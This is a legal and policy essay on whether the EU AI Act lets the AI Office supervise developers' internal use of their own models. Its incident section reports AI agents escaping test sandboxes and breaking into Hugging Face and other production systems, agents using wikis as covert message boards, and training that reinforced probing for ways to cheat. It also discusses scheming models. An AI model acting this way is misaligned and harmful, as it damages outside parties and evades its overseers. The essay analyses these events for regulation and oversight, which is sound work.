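# Supervising AI developers' internal use of their models: the AI Office's mandate and the EU law of market placement

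## What internal deployment is and how the EU AI Act is built

Internal deployment means making an AI model or system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. A company may let its own engineers write code with a new model for months before any customer sees it, and it may decide never to release the model. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises the developers of these models through a department called the AI Office.

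Most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer first makes a model available on the EU market, which the law calls "placing on the market". A model used only inside the company may never be placed on the market. Whether the Act still covers such a model is an open question, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act.

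### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) bases its definition of internal deployment on the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey that separates deployment for the developer's own use from deployment to the public or to private customers. A sale to a single corporate client is therefore external, even if the public never hears of it.

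Internal deployment can last a few months or the whole life of a model. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023, while Meta kept TestGen-LLM, a tool that generates code, for its own work on Instagram and Facebook. Stix and colleagues gathered these cases from company statements, an academic paper and press reports. They concede that the public evidence is thin, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the cases are.

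Who can use the model varies too. A company may give access to its whole staff, perhaps including contractors, to one research team, or only to its leadership. Other AI systems can also be users, and Stix and colleagues allow that they may be the only ones.

Pistillo mentions internal use in human resources, legal and research departments. Employees may ask the model an occasional question, much as a customer would, or hand over part of a project and build on the result. The system may also work as a virtual colleague that makes its own decisions on a project and, in the extreme case, runs large parts of the company's operations. The use that worries most writers on this subject is automated AI research, in which AI models design, train or improve later AI models with little human work. Pistillo separates it from the other uses because some provisions of the Act seem to concern internal deployment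 in general, and others only research.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates development from internal deployment at the point where a system becomes operational. Before that point the system is still being built; afterwards it performs tasks and produces value inside the company. The boundary is less clear during a training run. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model and its testing, Anthropic wrote that it had put several snapshots of the model into provisional internal use during late-stage training, and that a growing number of staff adopted them. Those snapshots were in development and in use at the same time, so a rule that exempts development but covers use has to classify them as one or the other.

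The boundary between internal deployment and external release is also unclear at one point. Developers sometimes give early access to outside testers or government partners, and Stix and colleagues still list these among the groups that may use an internal system. Most people would call a model unreleased if only five outside testers had access to it, but a lawyer would first ask whether the developer had supplied it to anyone.

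AI companies say that they "deploy" a model when they put it to any use, inside or outside the company. The Act defines a "deployer" more narrowly, as whoever uses an AI *system* under their own authority.

### Models and systems

A model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that turns an input into an output. It becomes a system when somebody adds the parts that let people or programs use it, such as a user interface, the example given in recital 97 of the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles).

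A company can build two systems from one trained model and release only one of them. Customers might get a chatbot, which runs the model behind a public website with a chat window, content filters and usage limits. The company might also use the same model internally as a research assistant, connected to its private code and permitted to run programs and start training runs. Kwon and Casper draw much the same contrast, and add that developers often work in-house with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. In that case the model itself also differs from the one the public gets, and tests of the released product are a poor guide to the internal system.

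The distinction matters legally because the Act sets separate duties for systems and general-purpose models, and a developer that builds a staff tool on its own model is dealing with both. For systems, the Act adds a second trigger besides market placement, "putting into service", which includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union. Apollo Research's *Internal deployment EU AI Act* points out that the Act's scope provision does not apply this term directly to general-purpose models, and attributes much of the remaining uncertainty to this.

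### A law built for products

The AI Act follows the tradition of EU product-safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer must ensure that a product meets the requirements before first supplying it in the Union, and public authorities then monitor the market and can act against dangerous goods. The law mostly leaves what happens inside the factory to the manufacturer. The Commission explains the terms these laws share in a notice called the Blue Guide, which Pistillo consults wherever the Act leaves a term undefined.

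The rules on high-risk AI systems, such as tools that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness, show the pattern most clearly and resemble those for medical devices. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, in line with existing product-safety legislation. The provider must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before placing it on the market or otherwise putting it into service, and must register it in a public database. Afterwards, the provider must report serious incidents and correct faults. A provider that follows the European technical standards has a presumption of conformity.

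It makes sense to attach duties to market entry because the date is usually easy to establish, the provider controls it, and for most products the people at risk are the buyers and those around them. Kwon and Casper argue that regulation misses internal deployment because regulators of advanced AI adopted the assumptions behind this design: that development is finished before deployment starts, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should attach when a product enters the market. None of these assumptions fits a partly trained model that already works on its developer's code.

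The criticism is right about the general design, but product law can also cover goods that someone uses without ever selling them. Under the Blue Guide, "putting into service" extends the rules beyond the moment of supply to the first use by the end user, and the AI Act adopts this concept for AI systems. Kwon and Casper accept that this may bring in-house systems within the Act. How much of the gap the concept closes depends on definitions written with products in mind.

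### Who has duties and who enforces them

The central actor is the provider, who develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system. In the European Commission's example, the firm that develops a CV-screening tool is a provider and the bank that screens applicants with it is a deployer. If the firm screened its own applicants with the tool, it could be both. The Act also applies to providers based outside the Union if they place a model or system on the Union market or put a system into service there.

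The AI Office, whose powers legally belong to the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, while market surveillance authorities in each member state supervise most AI systems. The AI Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act, expanded the Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office now enforces the bans on certain AI practices and the transparency rules for systems "offered by the same provider as the underlying general-purpose AI model" and for systems integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for other systems, except those that EU institutions use, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees.

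When an AI company builds a research assistant on its own model, the same company develops both the model and the system. This suggests that the AI Office is the natural supervisor, if a tool only for staff counts as something the company "offers".

### Two tiers of duties for general-purpose models

The lower tier applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with some exemptions for open-source models. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model and give certain information to companies that build systems with it. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. These are largely duties towards customers and rights holders.

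The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission lists risks such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, the distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, and models that escape human control. Providers in this tier must also assess and mitigate such risks, evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. They may show compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with nearly a thousand stakeholders taking part.

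The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which puts it in the upper tier, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer). A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under twelve days. The presumption is rebuttable, so a provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

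The threshold is based on a model's training, not its release, so a model can pass it before anyone outside the company knows the model exists. Passing the threshold determines the model's tier, but not whether the duties of that tier have begun. At least one duty begins early. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says providers must notify the Commission "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models".

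### The dates

The Act has begun to apply in stages, and the AI Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the dates of some of them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
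| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions and first prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over these providers apply |
| 2 August 2027 | The Act applies to general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems apply |
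| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI systems within regulated products apply |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose models had duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission can now also demand information, request access to a model and impose fines, but it expects the dialogues to remain its first tool. Providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, but whether a model qualifies depends on when the provider placed it on the market, and a model that has never left the company may have no such date.

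### The question

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^25 operations, connects the model to its own code and computers, and lets only its staff use it for a year. Has anything happened that triggers the Act, either for the model or for the system around it? If so, does any authority, particularly the AI Office, have a mandate to act?

The two questions need separate answers. A company can have an obligation that nobody may yet enforce, as in the year of duties without enforcement. An authority can also have wide powers over "providers" but be unable to use them against a company that has not legally become one.

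Pistillo also warns against confusing when a provider's duties begin with whether the Act covers a model at all. Some duties require a provider to deal with risks before it releases a model, for instance during development. But these duties concern models that the Act covers, and they don't settle whether it covers a model that its developer uses in-house and never releases. If the developer in the example had brought its model to market after the year was over, the argument would be about how early its duties began, but if it never does, the argument is about whether it had any duties.

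Each side can find support in the texts. According to recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Conversely, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for such a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Neither passage addresses whether research on the next model is essential to the product that eventually results from it.

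## What developers do with their models in-house, and the case for outside supervision

Almost everything outsiders know about internal use comes from the developers, through system cards, interviews and, since July 2026, incident reports. This evidence is enough to show that internal use is normal at leading companies, but it is much weaker on how long the use lasts and how much work the models do.

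### How long models stay inside

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but the system cards of 2026 are less exact about timing. Pistillo's chapter quotes Anthropic's statement that it used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and points to a passage where OpenAI mentions internal use of an unfinished version of GPT-5.5. The chapter gives a duration only for GPT-4. Internal use before release therefore looks routine, but an outsider can't tell from these statements whether the public gets a model weeks or months after the company's own staff.

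Developers never release some of their models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. One of them later drove an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that only a few of its staff used this model, for internal research, and that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Meta's TestGen-LLM, an earlier in-house model, was a narrow programming tool, whereas OpenAI calls its prototype "highly capable".

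OpenAI changed its description of the prototype within a week. On 21 July it described the prototype as a pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 28 July, in an update to *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), it wrote that it had never intended to release the model. Outsiders could not verify either description, although the difference may decide which duties apply under a law based on market placement.

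### How much of the work the models do

Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, according to a 2024 source that Stix and colleagues cite. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Amodei later said that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Kwon and Casper, whose paper describes the situation in January 2026.

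These percentages are a poor measure of how work is divided between engineers and models. If an engineer spends a day specifying and correcting what a model writes in minutes, the model has written nearly all the code but perhaps not done most of the work. Both figures also come from the companies, which sell AI tools to other programmers and so have a commercial reason to report high numbers.

Public statements about models' role in AI research are vaguer. Amodei has said that Claude is playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set March 2028 as the target for "a true automated AI researcher". Anthropic does use a defined threshold, which is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reported that its 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 could not, but added that models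 with very good supporting software might not be far off. Here too the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and publishes the result. Pistillo wrote in May 2026 that developers could not yet fully automate AI research, though models were managing longer and more complex parts of it.

Internal use also extends beyond code and research. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for Grok, his company's model, to read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, and match them with users. The company would run the model itself, but the effects would fall on the network's users. This matters because a test in recital 97 of the AI Act is whether an internal process affects the rights of natural persons.

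### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had left their isolated test environment compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal-only prototype, and OpenAI says the prototype had "the broadest confirmed role". The company found that the agents had been trying to complete their test and that no human had directed the attack.

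| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise part of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
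| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

About eight weeks passed between the first observation inside OpenAI and the public disclosure. Axios reported that Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but not which model powered the agent. OpenAI's own discovery began with an alert about its internal network, six days after the intrusion had ended. The company wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

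METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The assignment therefore excluded the warnings of May and June, which matter most for judging whether the company could have prevented the intrusion.

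Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three test runs in which Claude models had entered other organisations' production systems. Anthropic had found them by reviewing more than 140,000 runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's case. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The failure rate was about one in 47,000 runs, but a company that tests on this scale can expect some failures even at that rate.

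OpenAI agents also used German wiki sites as makeshift message boards. The company filed an incident report about this with the EU, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which found no theft and no measurable harm. OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour when it occurs in training, evaluation or deployment, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS.

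The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, so a sceptic could fairly say that they are evidence about how companies contain models under test, and only indirect evidence about internal deployment. There is less evidence on ordinary internal use. One secondary source, Agentpedia's *OpenAI Hugging Face evaluation security incident* (2026), records that OpenAI paused limited internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures in internal use, and added new evaluations and monitoring. Testing and internal use also overlapped for the Hugging Face prototype, which staff were using for research in the same period that OpenAI trained and tested it.

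### Which authority could act

When the intrusion took place, the Commission could not yet investigate or fine a provider of general-purpose models. Those powers began on 2 August, as Soares (2026) noted a few days earlier in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. However, Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

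Whether the Act covers the incidents at all is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins once a model is on the market, and OpenAI's prototype was never placed there. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the European think tank cep, also finds no clear duty to report, adding that the Act excludes testing before market placement. This argument would be harder for OpenAI to make about GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, although the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the version customers get.

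A Commission official has taken a position in between. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the rules do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports the statement, suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes with the companies. Even if the reading holds, the AI Office's mandate would begin only once the model had escaped. The Office could investigate the damage, but it could not have asked about the warnings in May and June while there was still time to act on them.

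In late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests covered safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models already on the market, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. None of these subjects is internal use as such. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and the AI Office sent more questions on 6 November.

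In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed incident reports. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture, she said, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

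In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemptions. If the Commission adopts that theory, the proceedings will test how far its mandate extends into a developer's own research.

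In the United States, state authorities acted first. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents, The Next Web reported. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to report certain serious events, including loss of control over a model. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the duty would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means staging attacks to find weaknesses). A developer could argue that it need not report an intrusion that began in a structured test, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

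### The case for supervision and the objections to it

The argument for supervision has four premises: internal models are more capable than public ones, they run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, outsiders get no signals about them, and they shape later models. Stix and colleagues develop this argument at length, as do Kwon and Casper. Pistillo also refers readers to *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, for an overview of the threats.

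A capable model with weak safeguards is a reason for its developer to be careful. It is also a reason for outside supervision if the model could harm others and the developer might not notice or report the harm. The July intrusion met both conditions, because Hugging Face suffered the damage and OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

**Capability.** A developer must have a model before it can sell it, so the most capable models exist inside companies first. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that companies might also release less of their best work, because a developer that automates its own research can pull ahead of its competitors and has an interest in not showing them how. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI kept its prototype in-house, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were all released to the public.

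The evidence comes from very few firms, mostly OpenAI and Anthropic, whose habits may not be typical. That is a good reason not to impose duties on every company that builds AI for its own use. It is a weaker objection to the proposal by Stix and colleagues, which covers only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because few companies build such systems and OpenAI and Anthropic are among them. Virkkunen has also cited incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico.

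Companies give their internal systems access to private code and training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that companies also sometimes let employees rewrite the systems' instructions, so a malicious or careless insider could make a system do harm. Internal systems may also call on one another with little human oversight, and can then behave in ways that testing each system alone would not reveal.

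Developers can answer that they know their own staff, control the environment and already have safeguards. Leading companies have adopted safety policies that include thresholds for automated AI research. Stix and colleagues concede that no public evidence shows whether companies scrutinise internal systems less than released ones. OpenAI's technical report partly supports the developers, since the company concluded that its product guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. But those guardrails were switched off in the tests, where the company was running its internal prototype.

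OpenAI had switched off the filters because a test of the worst a model can do has to run without them. A supervisor who insisted on product safeguards would make the measurement useless. This is the clearest case of supervision hindering research, including safety research. A sensible rule would leave the model under test alone and regulate the test conditions, such as the model's isolation, its access to the internet and the monitoring of its actions. OpenAI has announced stricter measures in all three areas since the incident, so it evidently considers them compatible with research.

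Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because a company's internal choices determine which products it can offer later, and when. Stix and colleagues fear that a company might unknowingly use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to do the work of its AI researchers. Such a model could gain access and resources undetected, and tests of the finished product might come too late.

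This is the most speculative of the four premises. It depends on models taking over much more of AI research than anyone has independently shown, and on their having hidden goals. OpenAI's investigation offers modest related evidence. In a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training reinforced this behaviour. A fault that begins inside the company can therefore carry over into a later model even if the models doing the research have no hidden goals. Supervising research at this stage would be burdensome, however, because teams change their experiments constantly. If they had to wait for approval of each one, they would lose time on thousands of harmless runs. A duty to report defined events would be much less burdensome.

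Once a product is on the market, users complain, researchers study it, journalists write about it and competitors look for flaws. Kwon and Casper argue that none of this happens with an internal model, so the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing begins.

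The companies can reply that both of them informed the Commission before the public, and that OpenAI published a detailed, unflattering account. But the outside victim of the Hugging Face intrusion announced it before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Between 13 and 19 July the agents also attacked OpenAI's internal network, and if they had attacked nothing else, no outsider could have raised the alarm. As Virkkunen remarked, companies do not always know what their agents are doing, and they cannot report what they have not noticed. A supervisor that only read incident reports would miss the same incidents, so it would also need to ask how the developer monitors its models.

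Giving a supervisor more access to a company's secrets also increases the risk that those secrets will get out. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, and a journalist asked how the Commission would protect it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission's spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics. The Commission had also met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but they had not yet agreed on access.

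The security objection is strongest when a supervisor wants a copy of the model, because a thief could then steal it from the supervisor. It is much weaker when the supervisor wants only a list of the models in internal use or a report that one has escaped, because neither would let a thief run a model. Stix and colleagues propose a level of access between these two, in which developers would share what an internal system can do, how they tested it and which safeguards apply, but only with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

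## Placing on the market, making available and putting into service

A supervisor can demand a list of internal models only from a company that the law covers. Whether the AI Act covers the developer of a general-purpose model depends mainly on three terms in Article 3: "making available on the market", "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Their wording comes from product law, where goods normally leave the factory before anyone uses them.

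The AI Omnibus appears not to have changed the definitions. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the Act's core requirements are unchanged, so the wording Pistillo quoted in May 2026 should still be current.

### What the definitions require

A company makes a system or model available on the market when, as part of a commercial activity, it supplies it "for distribution or use on the Union market", with or without payment (Article 3(10)). Placing on the market is the first time this happens, so it can happen only once for each system or model (Article 3(9)). Putting into service applies only to AI systems, not models (Article 3(11)). A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its intended purpose, either "for first use directly to the deployer" or "for own use in the Union".

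Much depends on the word "supply", which the Act does not define. Pistillo infers that it means making something available, because the Blue Guide, the Commission's notice on product rules, and several product regulations connect the two terms. The inference is circular for Article 3(10), which defines making available as a kind of supply. In ordinary language, supply also requires two parties, and a company that gives its engineers a tool has not supplied anyone else. But Article 3(11) covers supply for a company's "own use", so a company can supply itself, at least under that definition. A developer's lawyer would answer that the legislators had to add "for own use" because supply does not normally include it, and that they did not add those words to Article 3(10).

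The phrase "use on the Union market" raises a similar doubt. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, which Pistillo cites, interpret "use" broadly, as covering any moment of a system's life after market placement or putting into service. That interpretation doesn't cover a model that has reached neither point. Under the Blue Guide, supplying a product counts as making it available only if the product is "intended for end use on the Union market". Employees are the end users of a staff tool, but it is odd to call their office a market. Article 3(11) refers to use "in the Union" and Article 3(10) to use "on the Union market", and Pistillo accepts that this difference may count against treating in-house use as market placement.

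Most work at an AI company is commercial in the everyday sense, but the Blue Guide describes commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context", which again seems to assume that somebody else receives the goods. Pistillo finds better support for treating internal use as commercial in the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation, where acting "in the course of a commercial activity" includes use in the trader's own business. A company that imported wood to panel its own offices would meet that definition. However, the definition belongs to another law, and both sides can use it. It shows that EU legislators can treat own use as commercial, but also that they can say so explicitly, which they did not do in the AI Act.

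"For own use" is the clearest phrase because it requires neither a market nor an outside recipient. The system must still have an intended purpose, which the Act bases on what the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Pistillo reasons that if a provider means to deploy a system internally, internal deployment is its intended purpose. A staff tool has no sales material and may have few instructions, so a supervisor might have to rely on the technical documentation, which is a practical difficulty but hardly a legal obstacle. A developer that gives its staff in the Union an AI system for their work has therefore very probably put the system into service.

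### Two triggers for systems, one for models

Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. On a literal reading, a developer that connects a model to its own code and gives the result to its engineers has put a system into service but has not placed the model on the market.

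A supervisor would gain little if the Act covered only the system and not the model. The strictest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses. The National Law Review's list of sensitive areas includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and credit scoring, but not software engineering or AI research. The duties to assess systemic risk, evaluate the model and protect it from theft come from the rules on models. If those rules do not apply, the Act may cover a developer's AI research assistant but impose almost no duties in relation to it.

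The developer's legal status also depends on placement on the market. Under the definition that the European Commission (2025) repeats in its guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that trains a model but never places it on the market is not that model's provider, even if it is the provider of others.

Two more passages support the literal reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. According to recital 97, providers' duties should apply "once" their models are on the market.

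Pistillo objects that the outcome would be perverse, because the Act would apply to in-house systems built on narrow, less capable models but not to those built on general-purpose ones. This is a good objection to a reading that excludes the systems from the Act as well as the models. But a literal reader can accept that the Act covers every in-house system and still deny that it covers the model inside. Pistillo also concedes that the difference might be deliberate, citing a 2024 commentary by Van Eecke and Regenhardt that describes the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems.

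Prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI's prototype is a difficult example because staff used it for research, which has its own exemptions. Pistillo sets out two ways to reach the same conclusion for internal models in general, and one is considerably better than the other.

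### A broad reading of market placement

The simpler argument uses only the definitions:

1. A provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available on the Union market.
2. It makes the model available by supplying it for use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.
3. A developer can supply a model to its own staff.
4. When staff in the Union use the model for the developer's business, they use it on the Union market and in the course of a commercial activity.
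5. A developer that gives these staff access to a new model for their work therefore places it on the market.

The first two steps follow from Articles 3(9) and 3(10). The third is open to challenge because only Article 3(11) mentions own use, and the fourth is open to challenge because an office is not obviously part of a market.

Another problem is that the conclusion nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. According to Pistillo, the only remaining difference would be that putting into service covers use in any context, while placing on the market covers only use in a business context. For a commercial developer, the words "for own use" in Article 3(11) would then add almost nothing, and lawyers are reluctant to accept an interpretation that leaves part of a text without effect. This interpretation would also remove the asymmetry in Article 2(1)(a),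 because putting into service would in effect become a trigger for models, when the legislators made it one only for systems.

The terms already overlap in some cases, as a defender of the broad reading could point out. For example, a developer that sells a system directly to the first company that uses it both places it on the market and puts it into service. But this overlap is only partial, since a shop can place a product on the market long before anyone uses it. Under the broad reading, a company could hardly ever put a system into service without also placing it on the market.

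The Commission's guidelines include a model used for internal processes among their examples of market placement, but only if a product or service for outsiders depends on those processes or they affect people's rights. Pistillo sees some confirmation of the broad reading in this example. But the conditions would be pointless if every use in the provider's own business were market placement, so the example is better evidence against the broad reading than for it. Pistillo does not press the argument, and has doubts about whether it respects the natural meaning of "placing on the market".

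### Building the model into an internal system

The more promising argument runs through the system that contains the model:

1. To use a general-purpose model in-house, a developer normally builds it into an AI system.
2. By giving this system to its staff in the Union for their work, the developer puts it into service for its own use.
3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
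4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply to the internal model, in addition to any duties for the system.

Under this argument, "putting into service" keeps its own meaning. The developer plainly puts the system into service under Article 3(11), and the recital states what follows for the model.

The first step, a claim about how companies work, is mostly right. A model can do little for a research team until somebody connects it to data, code and computers. Pistillo's example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in 2025. AlphaEvolve is clearly a system. According to the company, it has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on.

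A researcher could also load a model and question it with a few lines of code. Pistillo accepts that a model outside any system would stay outside the Act until the developer released it or built it into one. This gap is probably small. In its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission counts interfaces for input and output among a system's components, so even a simple program around the model might be enough. A developer that kept a model unconnected to avoid the Act would also lose much of the model's usefulness.

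The main uncertainty in the second step is the date of first use. When Anthropic let its staff use snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, "first use" could have been the day the first researcher had access or the day the company made a snapshot a regular work tool. The Act's research exemptions may also exclude some systems entirely.

Whether internal use counts as market placement also matters for models that a developer later releases. If it does, the duties that depend on placement begin when staff start to use the model, rather than when customers do. Pistillo cites a May 2026 METR report, according to which the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

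### How much weight a recital has

The third step is the weakest because its rule appears only in a recital, not in an article. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may "cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule. But a recital cannot derogate from the law's provisions. Pistillo cites a line of cases for this principle, from *Nilsson* (1998) to *Secab* (2026). A court would therefore ask whether recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or changes it.

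The argument for treating the recital as an explanation is that Article 3 leaves "supply" undefined and does not deal with models inside systems. Developers usually build models into systems, so somebody has to decide when the model inside has reached the market. The recital does not contradict any definition. On this view, it answers a question that the articles leave open, which is a normal use of a recital.

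The opposing case starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but to providers of models only when they place them on the market. The recital would extend the second trigger, putting into service, to models whenever a developer uses its own system. Its wording also favours the critics. Saying that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" treats it as if its provider had placed it there, and legislators would normally put such a rule in an article. Pistillo raises the possibility that they saw no need to mention putting models into service in Article 2, but offers this only as speculation.

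The European Commission has adopted the recital's rule in its guidelines and also applies it when a developer supplies a model outside the Union and a customer then builds it into a system and puts that system into service in the Union. It does so to ensure that "all general-purpose AI models used in the Union" comply with the Act. This aim is broad enough to include models that only the developer's own staff use, although the Commission gives it for a different situation.

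On balance, the integration argument is the better of the two, but a court could reject it on a reasonable reading of the text. It is strongest for systems that are themselves clearly used in the Union, because the recital's status is then the only point in dispute.

### The exclusion for purely internal processes

Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes "in any case", provided that they are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect natural persons' rights. Both conditions must be met, so a process that affects somebody's rights falls outside the exclusion even if no product or service depends on it.

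Pistillo quotes the exclusion in a footnote but leaves it out when he summarises the integration argument. As summarised, the argument treats any integration as enough, so it would impose the full duties even on a model that only books meeting rooms. The exclusion makes the result much narrower, because an in-house model inside a system is then subject to the duties only if the process it serves is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights.

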